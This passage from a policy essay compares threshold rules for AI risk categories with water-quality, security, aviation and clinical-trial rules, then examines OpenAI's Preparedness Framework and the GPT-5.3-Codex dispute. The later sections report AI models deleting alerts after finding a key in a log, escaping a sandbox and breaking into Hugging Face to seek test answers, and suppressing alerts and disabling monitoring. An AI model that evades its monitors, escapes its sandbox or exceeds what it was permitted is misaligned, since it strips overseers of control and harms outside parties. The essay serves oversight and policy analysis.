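Tony Warn, a policy manager at the Environment Agency, raised a different objection, asking what would stop someone from adding "lots of pristine clean quality elements" to weaken the test on the one bad element. In the example, four clean elements would reduce the chance of detection from 64% to 37%. Under an any-one rule, adding a category can't normally remove a trigger, but it can if each test requires stronger evidence as the list grows. An AI developer that wants to correct for multiple tests should therefore fix the list of categories and the required confidence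 together, before testing the model.

Ellis saw considerable merit in a simpler approach. The regulator would choose two or three elements carefully, test each at 95%, and accept an overall risk of 10% or 15% for borderline water.

### Pooling the evidence

Ellis and a group of officials also considered combining the evidence from all the elements. Their method turned the confidence for each element into a standard score, added the scores and divided the sum by the square root of the number of elements. For example, if four elements give 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence that a lake is at least Moderate, the pooled confidence is 97%, even though no single element reaches 95%.

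Pooling makes sense if all the elements respond to the same pollution, because each then measures the same thing. If they respond to different kinds, good results for one can hide damage from another. The group tried both methods on five British lakes, using partly estimated data. One out, all out gave Rollesby Broad in Norfolk no chance of being Good and classified it as Moderate. Pooling raised the confidence that it was Good or better to 27.2%, which was enough to classify it as Good because the regulator gives water the benefit of the doubt. Geoff Phillips, the agency's lake specialist, said the results had persuaded him to prefer one out, all out. The group agreed, since in practice the elements would almost always reflect at least partly different pressures.

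The same distinction is useful for AI tests. Three tests of whether a model can troubleshoot the same laboratory procedure measure one ability, so pooling their results would reduce the effect of chance. A biology test and a hacking test measure different dangers, so a good result in one is no reason to ignore a bad result in the other.

The officials also agreed not to choose the method after seeing the data, a rule they called "Cake's Law" after the saying about having your cake and eating it. Otherwise, a regulator could apply "one out, all out" to a river it wanted to fail and pool the evidence for a river it wanted to pass.

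### The criticism and defence of one out, all out

Critics also object that the rule hides progress. If a river fails on four elements and recovers on three, its overall rating may not change. The public then sees no result from years of work, and a government has less reason to pay for more. The remedy is to publish the rating for each element alongside the overall rating, just as separate category ratings would show the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

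*How bad is bad water?*, an article on the Polish water-policy site Wodne Sprawy, defends the rule as precautionary because it protects the most sensitive element. The article also describes how missing data can make a country that measures less look cleaner, if countries rate their water using only the elements they measured. One proposed change to the directive would allow a chemical rating only when all the required elements had results. More rivers would go unrated, but the ratings would be more comparable.

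AI developers should adopt this proposal. Under an any-one rule, a model with unfinished biology tests counts as safe in biology unless the policy has a rule for missing results. A missing result should count as "not cleared", and the developer should not be able to give the model an overall rating until every category has a result.

Ellis's percentages apply less well to AI, because they depend on who has the burden of proof. British regulators needed strong evidence that a polluter had failed. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating it as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If a developer required 95% confidence that a model was *below* a threshold, a model exactly on the threshold would trigger the rule 95% of the time in one category alone. Errors in AI tests may also be correlated across categories. A team that is poor at drawing out a model's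 abilities could underestimate it in every category, and an any-one rule would not correct for that.

Regulators can also take new samples from a river, using measures that scientists have linked to known kinds of pollution. If they wrongly pass the river, they may discover the mistake in time to clean the water. A developer can retest a model too, but it can't take back copies of the weights once it has published them.

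### Security ratings that follow the highest impact

The US government uses a highest-rating rule for its computer systems. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, is a mandatory standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal agencies rate how much harm would follow if a system lost each of three things:

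- **Confidentiality:** people without permission could read the information.
- **Integrity:** someone could improperly change or destroy it.
- **Availability:** people who need the information could not get to it.

Each gets a rating of low, moderate or high impact, and the whole system takes the highest of the three ratings. Security specialists call this the "high water mark".

In an invented example, an agency runs a system that publishes storm warnings. The information is public, so a loss of confidentiality would have a low impact. False warnings would be serious, so the integrity rating is moderate. An outage during a hurricane could lead to deaths, so the availability rating is high, which makes the system's overall rating high. If the agency chooses all its safeguards by the overall rating, it will pay for strict confidentiality safeguards for public information.

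The complaint is that the standard over-classifies systems. Taking the maximum makes a high overall rating likely. Three properties with three possible ratings each give 27 combinations, of which 19 (70%) are high overall, 7 are moderate and 1 is low. Real systems are not spread evenly over these combinations, so this doesn't mean that 70% of them are high. But the share of combinations rated high grows quickly as properties are added, and a fourth property would raise it to 65 out of 81, or 80%.

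The maximum rating correctly shows whether a system needs serious protection, but not which kind. The agency could avoid the waste by keeping all three ratings and matching its safeguards to them. OpenAI similarly promised in its 2023 framework to suit safeguards to the category that was high. An AI developer should use the overall rating for decisions about the whole model, such as whether to release it, and the separate ratings to choose protections.

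FIPS 199 also shows that a rule can work without probabilities. Agencies rate the impact of a loss and don't have to estimate how often it will happen, which suits AI developers who lack such estimates. But the agencies have a much easier list to work with, because nearly any harm to stored information involves someone reading it, changing it or blocking access to it. OpenAI, by contrast, has already changed its list of AI risks and expects to review it again. An agency also knows what its system is for, while a general-purpose model may have uses that nobody foresaw when setting the categories.

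### One in a billion per flight hour

The earlier example of a 1.5% limit divided equally among four categories has a precedent in aircraft design. Engineers treat a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people as acceptable only if its average probability is about one in a billion per flight hour or less. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s and the British rules that followed:

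1. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. It estimated that 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such faults together.
3. It assumed that no more than 100 different system failures could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the limit: one per billion hours.

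The International Federation of Airworthiness instead says that system faults had been causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, so a limit of one was a deliberate improvement. The two accounts give the same limit but differ on whether it kept aircraft as safe as before or made them four times as safe.

*System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), explains that the total limit was divided because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed all its systems together. With a limit for each failure, a team working on the brakes can check its own design without waiting for the team working on the engines. An AI developer's biology and cybersecurity teams could work separately too.

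Dividing the overall limit among possible failures keeps the total risk within it only if the number of failures is right, and the JAA acknowledged choosing 100 "arbitrarily". With 300 possible failures, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three per 10 million hours, three times what was intended. The FAA also allows some leeway, since an estimate up to three times the limit can count as "on the order of" one in a billion. In practice, many failures will be well below their limits, which leaves room for an undercount or for some estimates above the limit. AI developers have far fewer categories to count, but each may include many routes to disaster, so a category's share of the limit has to cover all of them.

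Besides setting a numerical probability limit, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable the failure seems. If experience shows that a supposedly negligible failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't make it acceptable. The FAA says the figures apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards and are not targets for the accident rate. Using both requirements resembles the earlier rule with two tests for models A and B.

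Engineers can't confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by watching an aircraft fly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Instead, they combine the failure rates of individual parts, known from service records, and check whether one event could disable several parts that are supposed to be independent. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Many of the dangers on OpenAI's list also involve people who want to cause harm, and the JAA's guidance explicitly excludes sabotage. An attacker will choose the safeguard that is easiest to defeat, so a safeguard can fail more often once someone finds that it is the weakest, which doesn't happen with an engine part.

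The FAA exempts cabin equipment for emergency evacuations from its probability limits because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely each scenario is. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Capability thresholds with fixed duties are a similar solution for AI, and they are easier to justify than a one-in-a-billion figure that a developer could not support with data.

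For new kinds of systems, the FAA advises engineers who lack the data to validate their assumptions to build extra caution into the design or the analysis. They can later use data from service to relax that caution, for example by allowing longer gaps between inspections. An AI developer could likewise start with low thresholds and raise one only after evidence showed that models near it were less dangerous than expected. The absence of a catastrophe would be poor evidence for this, since even a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing one would probably not do so for decades.

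## Setting thresholds when any one of them can fire

A developer that starts with low thresholds will get more false alarms, and under an any-one rule, one in any category is enough to trigger action. Two numbers describe how well a category's test works: its *false-alarm rate*, the chance that it flags a model below the threshold, and its *power*, the chance that it flags a model that has crossed it.

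### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose each test has a false-alarm rate of *a*, and a model is below the threshold in all *k* categories. One test stays silent with probability 1 − *a*. If the tests err independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14.3% with three categories, 18.5% with four, as in the water example, and 40.1% with ten. The risk also builds up over time. A developer that tests four safe models a year in three categories runs twelve tests and has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

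The table shows how often three rules would trigger with three categories, 5% false alarms and 80% power.

| Categories truly above the threshold | Any-one | At least two of three | All-together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| One | 82.0% | 7.9% | 0.2% |
| Two | 96.2% | 65.6% | 3.2% |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |

If a model has crossed the threshold in only one category, the any-one rule misses it when that category's test fails and neither of the other two gives a false alarm. The rule therefore triggers with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 82%. About two percentage points of this come from cases where the test for the dangerous category fails but another category gives a false alarm, so the developer may delay the right model but prepare the wrong safeguards.

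When a model has crossed only one threshold, the all-together rule detects it only if one correct result coincides with two false alarms, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.2%. Even when a model has crossed all three thresholds, this rule misses it almost half the time. The any-one rule produces more false alarms, but it is far more likely to detect a model that has crossed a threshold.

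### Errors that several tests share

When one team runs every test, the tests' errors may be correlated, which would reduce the combined false-alarm rate. That rate would be 5% if all three tests wrongly flagged the same models and 15% if their false alarms never coincided, so the 14.3% for independent errors is already close to the worst case.

Shared errors are a bigger problem for missed alarms. Suppose a team elicits a model's full capabilities in 80% of releases, and each test then has 95% power. In the other 20%, the team overlooks a technique that matters in every category, and each test has only 20% power. Average power is still 80%. But if a model has crossed all three thresholds, the any-one rule misses it about 10% of the time, compared with 0.8% if errors are independent. The all-together rule improves from 51% detection to 69%, because the tests succeed together more often. When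 only one category has crossed, the any-one rule still detects 82%, since there was no crossing for the other tests to detect.

Irregular's hacking tests suggest how much compaction might matter. This technique lets a model keep working past the limit on how much text it can handle at once. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which Irregular tested without making full use of compaction, succeeded in 37% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 41% of attempts to find and exploit flaws. It reported 79% and 80% for the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which had automatic compaction, even though Irregular gave that model only medium and hard challenges. Some of the gain presumably came from a better model, and scores for evading detection rose only from 43% to 49%. Still, compaction helps with any long task, so a team that left it out could underestimate a model's ability in self-improvement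 as well as in hacking.

A second team using its own methods might catch this kind of error, because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

### The price of stricter tests

Demanding stronger evidence from each test leads to more missed alarms, as it did for water. The figures below show how many more there are if a developer divides a combined false-alarm rate of 5% equally among its tests, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. The figures apply when test errors follow a bell curve and each test starts with 80% power.

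| Categories | False-alarm rate allowed per test | Power of each test | Extra test data needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | None |
| 3 | 1.67% | 64% | 43% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 60% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 46% | 89% |

With ten categories, each test would miss more than half the models that had crossed the threshold. More test questions can make up for this only when the errors come from chance, so they don't help if the team has overlooked a technique.

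The correction makes sense for a company that would abandon its rule if one in seven safe releases triggered it, but less sense if each alarm leads only to safeguards for its own category. An unneeded biology safeguard is the same burden whether the company tests two other categories or nine, so adding a cybersecurity test is not a reason to require stronger evidence before applying biology safeguards.

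### How likely is likely enough?

The usual 5% cut-off is a convention that doesn't reflect the consequences of being wrong. A developer can instead calculate a cut-off from those consequences. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of an unneeded safeguard, and *L* the loss from a missed alarm.

1. If the developer adds the safeguard, it wastes *C* when the model has not crossed. The expected waste is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
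2. If it doesn't, it suffers *L* when the model has crossed. The expected loss is *p* × *L*.
3. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

The Next Web put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to run over its lifetime, so similar monitoring would cost $200 million. Suppose also that, if the model is above the threshold, releasing it without monitoring carries a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe that monitoring would prevent. *L* is then $2 billion, and the cut-off is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 2), or about 9%. The developer should therefore add the monitoring even if it thinks the model has only a 10% chance of being above the threshold.

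*L* should be less than the full $200 billion, because most missed alarms would not end in catastrophe. Using the full amount would lower the cut-off to 0.1%, which almost any capable model would exceed.

*C* can also include more than money. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious link to hacking. If defenders fix fewer flaws as a result, *C* includes the attacks that follow. But *C* falls once a developer has built its safeguards. OpenAI expected most deployments to need few new safeguards, so *C* is small when it keeps treating each new model as High in biology.

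After a test, *p* depends on both the result and the developer's estimate before the test. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the probabilities are as follows.

| Probability before the test | If the test flags the model | If the test stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 2% |
| 40% | 91% | 12% |

A developer might start at 40% if the previous model had only just fallen short of the threshold. A negative test would still leave a 12% chance that the new model has crossed it. That is above the 9% cut-off, so the developer should act despite the negative result.

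The cost rule has the same weakness as the expected-harm rule, since nobody knows *L* precisely. In the example, halving *L* raises the cut-off to 17%, and doubling it lowers the cut-off to 5%. But both figures, like the original cut-off, are well below 50%. As long as a missed alarm is much worse than a needless safeguard, a developer should act before it believes the model has probably crossed the threshold.

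### Clinical trials with several endpoints

Medical researchers face the same choice between "any" and "all" when a trial has several *endpoints*, the outcomes used to judge a treatment. A heart drug might count as a success if it reduces either deaths or heart attacks. An ineffective drug then has two chances to succeed by luck, so regulators expect researchers to correct for this, for example by halving the error rate allowed for each endpoint.

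Other trials have to succeed on every endpoint. Regulators have traditionally wanted Alzheimer's drugs to improve both thinking and daily functioning. These trials need no correction for testing two endpoints, because a drug that doesn't help with one can't succeed through a lucky result on the other. But they have less power to detect a drug that works. If a drug works on both endpoints and the trial has an 80% chance of showing each effect, the chance of showing both is 64% if the two results are independent.

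A trial can also combine the two rules. For example, it can accept either of two outcomes but require several measurements to all improve for one of them. An AI developer can likewise use an any-one rule across its risk categories and an all-together rule within one of them.

### Three evaluations for High in cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's definition, a model's cybersecurity rating is High if it can either automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate finding and exploiting serious flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents of severe harm by either route and concluded that all of them had required three skills. It has an evaluation for each skill and considers strong results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

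| Evaluation | Skill | How a model succeeds | Models that OpenAI said fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking competitions | Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | At least once in 12 attempts | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| CVE-Bench | Working consistently | On a single attempt, averaged over three runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Cyber range | Carrying out complete attacks | At least once in 16 attempts | Neither |

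GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor had fallen short on CVE-Bench, scoring 87% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, and OpenAI called the two performances comparable. If it applied the same cut-off to both models, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could have changed the category's rating.

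An all-together rule makes this kind of accident more likely. If each evaluation has 80% power and their errors are independent, a model that is truly High passes all three with a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. Under the any-one rule, using this three-part test for cybersecurity and ordinary tests in the other two categories lowers the chance of any trigger from 82% to 56% for a model that is High only in cybersecurity. OpenAI could restore 80% power for the cybersecurity category alone by lowering the cut-offs until each evaluation has about 93% power. Positively correlated errors would also reduce the loss.

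OpenAI requires consistency on the grounds that an attacker whose tool keeps making mistakes can't run large operations unnoticed. That is plausible for an attack on a monitored network, but less convincing for finding flaws in software the attacker has copied, where nobody sees the failed attempts and one success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Past incidents also show what human attackers needed, but a model might be strong enough in one skill to make up for a weakness in another.

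OpenAI applies a different rule in biology. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory procedures, but above the median expert on virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI still treated it as High. If every biology test had been necessary, as in cybersecurity, the model would have stayed below the threshold. A policy should therefore state how to combine test results within each category as well as how to combine the categories.

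### When OpenAI "cannot rule out" a level

After GPT-5.3-Codex passed the three evaluations, OpenAI treated it as High because OpenAI could no longer rule that level out. Passing was necessary for a model to be High but didn't prove that it was, because the tests had no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real network.

OpenAI had already taken this approach in biology. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it used nearly the same wording for GPT-5's reasoning model the following month. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who couldn't say for sure that ChatGPT agent was dangerous but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His reasoning matches the cost rule. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from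 a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the precautionary rating to other developers as good practice.

With the burden of proof reversed this way, a developer applies safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. The any-one rule then resembles the Alzheimer's trials, because a model avoids safeguards only if the evidence shows that it is below the threshold in every category.

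Suppose each test wrongly clears at most 5% of models that have crossed its threshold. A model that has crossed the threshold in any category then avoids safeguards at most 5% of the time, however many categories there are. But if each test has an 80% chance of clearing a safe model, a model that is safe in all three categories passes all three tests only 51% of the time. The false-alarm rate rises from 14.3% to 49%.

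A precautionary rating can be temporary. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) called the first few days' results preliminary. The company could not yet rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it tightened its controls at once. Over the next weeks, specialists tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. If OpenAI had waited until it confirmed the rating on 1 September, the stricter controls would have started 25 days later.

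The phrase "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. Under OpenAI's framework, any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so strictly no test rules anything out. In practice, OpenAI does rule levels out, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex in self-improvement using two evaluations, one of which had only 20 problems. A model that failed all 20 could still, at 95% confidence, be able to solve up to 14% of such problems. A developer could make the phrase checkable by giving a probability, for example by treating a model as High unless the chance that it has crossed the High threshold is below 9%.

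The three-part cybersecurity test would have trouble meeting that standard. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being High before testing. If each evaluation has 80% power, a truly High model fails at least one of them 49% of the time. A model that fails one still has about a 25% chance of being High, so the cost rule would require safeguards. If each evaluation had 95% power, that chance would fall to just under 9%. On these assumptions, OpenAI's practice of rating a model below High after it fails one evaluation is safe only if the evaluations almost never miss a capable model.

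### What the Safety Advisory Group decides

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model within the framework's scope. These evaluations have *indicative thresholds*, scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a report. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. The group bases its finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable each test is.

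The group found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet the criteria for High in cybersecurity. The model solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, which supports this finding, though the limited use of compaction weakens that support. The group also advised OpenAI's leadership to make the cybersecurity evaluations harder, speed up work on safeguards and make sure outside testers were getting the most out of its models. It suggested looking for ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the two routes in the definition of High, which would help with a model that was dangerous in a way the three evaluations don't cover.

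Some judgment is unavoidable because a fixed score can't account for a leaked test, a model that refused to answer or one that deliberately did badly (sandbagging). For suspected sandbagging, the framework suggests better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. But allowing judgment would also let the group explain away a high score. OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so the people who want to release a model also choose those who assess it.

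A developer could reduce this problem by allowing the advisory group to rate a model higher than its scores suggest, but not lower without new test results and a published reason. This would add some false alarms, because a faulty test would count until someone repeated it. Under the cost rule, this is usually acceptable because a missed alarm is far worse than a repeated test.

Version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment it covers. OpenAI's more recent description of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), is looser. It explains how the company decides whether its protections are sufficient at each stage from training to release, and says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. An outsider checking a decision would first have to find out whether the group had reviewed it.

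## Adding conditions for risks that span several categories

The any-one rule is not triggered by a model that falls just short of the threshold in every category, however well a developer tests each one. Model B, for example, scores 60 in four categories against a threshold of 70. An expected-harm total can flag it by adding up the four moderate risks, but it still treats those risks as separate, and some abilities are more dangerous together. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact, yet each of its three baselines applied to one category at a time.

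A *joint condition* is a trigger that is met only when the same model has two or more named capabilities. It can cover this gap, but it can also weaken a rule, depending on where the developer puts it. In February 2026, OpenAI interpreted one of its own duties as including a joint condition, and critics accused it of breaking California law.

### How hacking skill, autonomy and misbehaviour combine

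Suppose a company uses a model internally to write code and run experiments. To do serious damage on its own, the model would have to attempt something its developers forbid, get past the barriers, and keep going long enough to finish. A tendency to misbehave makes the attempt more likely. Hacking skill helps the model escape its *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), take over accounts, or disable a monitor. *Long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, helps it recover from failures and complete a plan before anyone steps in.

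Because the model has to succeed at every step, the probabilities multiply. If it has a 10% chance at each of the three steps, assuming it got through the one before, its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If each chance rises to 30%, the overall chance rises to 2.7%, which is 27 times higher. A developer that scored the three abilities separately would see only a threefold increase in each.

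This combination can also undo protections in other categories. If a company relies on monitoring to stop people from using a model for biological weapons, it loses that protection when the model can switch the monitor off.

GPT-5.3-Codex did something similar in a hacking test. One scenario in the cyber range locks the model out if it sets off too many alerts. OpenAI reported that the model set them off, found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success. This means that a model can use its hacking skills against the system monitoring it, although it isn't evidence of a tendency to misbehave, because the testers had asked for an attack.

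### What version 2 said about the combination

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, cybersecurity is a tracked category and long-range autonomy is a research category, so they appear in separate tables. The relevant rows from OpenAI's text follow.

| | Cybersecurity, High level | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Can "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, without human direction |
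| Risk | More and larger cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks | No separate entry |
| Response | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external deployment; "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to cyberdefence | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" |

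*Misalignment* means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The High level lists safeguards against misalignment only for cybersecurity. It calls for security and protection against misuse for biology, and only security for self-improvement.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In its system card, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the cybersecurity row was "ambiguous" and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for every internal deployment at that level. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

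Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law lets major AI companies choose what to promise in their safety frameworks, but requires them to publish and follow those frameworks. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can reach millions of dollars.

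*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports three arguments from the group. The first was that OpenAI had reached the High threshold and did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Finally, it argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed.

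Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's claim that the documents were ambiguous. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations. It added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

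### Which reading is more convincing

OpenAI reads a phrase from the description of the risk as applying to the duty. This reading has some basis, since the framework says that the danger to OpenAI's own controls arises when hacking skill and autonomy occur together. The row on long-range autonomy also connects the two.

But the framework already covers models that lack autonomy. An appendix lists five claims that could show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", for which the suggested evidence is a set of evaluations of long-range autonomy. Under this text, showing that a model lacks autonomy is one way to meet the duty, but OpenAI reads it as a reason the duty never applies.

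The two readings would lead to similar safeguards for a model that lacked autonomy, but they differ on the burden of proof. The critics' reading required OpenAI to show in a safeguards report that the model lacked autonomy before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI's own reading required no such report unless the company found autonomy, and it had no robust test for that.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two halves of its condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking enough autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. Applying the stricter standard to both would have required OpenAI to rule out long-range autonomy.

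That would have been difficult, because the definitions overlap. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating complete operations, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate complete operations. But the definition of long-range autonomy also requires that the model be able to manipulate people when an attack requires it, so a model could reach High in cybersecurity without meeting that definition.

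The test results were mixed. OpenAI said the model was the first to reliably control a machine over unreliable connections, as one cyber range scenario required. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. When it stopped without solving one of Irregular's other challenges, it had often given up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to resume the run.

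OpenAI may therefore have been right about this model, but it did not have the tests to show it. Its defence relied mainly on the model's inability. Apollo Research, which found that the model was much better at sabotage than earlier ones, warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments of this kind.

OpenAI had already begun monitoring its internally deployed models five months earlier, and the system covered all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, through standard tools. But the system checked activity only afterwards, and OpenAI wrote that the system could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report for internal deployment would require. If the critics read the duty correctly, this monitoring did not meet it.

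### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, then moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned it might hold the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

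The attack combined hacking skill, autonomy and misbehaviour, but one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already rated High in both cybersecurity and biology, which satisfied the any-one rule. The remaining dispute was over whether OpenAI had put the right safeguards in place.

Johnston returned to his February complaint in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), saying that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". That model was newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. But it suggests that a finding of no autonomy can become out of date within months, so a developer that relies on one needs to test each new model for autonomy.

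Calvin and Johnston also thought that the models had met the definition of Critical in cybersecurity. Johnston saw one possible defense for OpenAI, which is that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and this might mean that a model has to take deep control of an operating system. But that condition doesn't apply to the other route to Critical, a novel attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

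SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED explained that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In February, the California Attorney General's office had declined to confirm or deny any investigation into the Midas complaint. After the attack, it acted publicly:

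- In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. A subpoena followed at the start of October, with further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).
- By then, the Federal Trade Commission was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs, and 15 other states were seeking information from OpenAI about the attack, as Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.
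- On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Bonta also said OpenAI reported in October that it had found agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the risk to OpenAI's own controls described in the cybersecurity row was no longer hypothetical.

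According to CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had made an extensive effort to address misaligned behaviour. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so the court could decide it without settling what the cybersecurity row meant in February.

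Since August, OpenAI has required enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. This trigger is much easier to check, because a company knows whether it has given a model tools even if it can't measure the model's autonomy.

The new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Even if the models had spread them evenly over two and a half days, they would have taken about 140 actions in half an hour, so an alert is useful only if someone can stop the model quickly.

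### When a joint condition widens or narrows a rule

For any two abilities *P* and *Q*, adding "or (*P* and *Q*)" to a list of triggers can only widen the range of cases it covers, and replacing "*P*" with "*P* and *Q*" can only narrow it. The table below applies both changes to misalignment safeguards. "Near High" means a model is slightly below the High threshold.

| Cybersecurity | Long-range autonomy | Original rule: High | Narrowed rule: High and autonomous | Widened rule: High, or near High and autonomous |
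|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Act | Act | Act |
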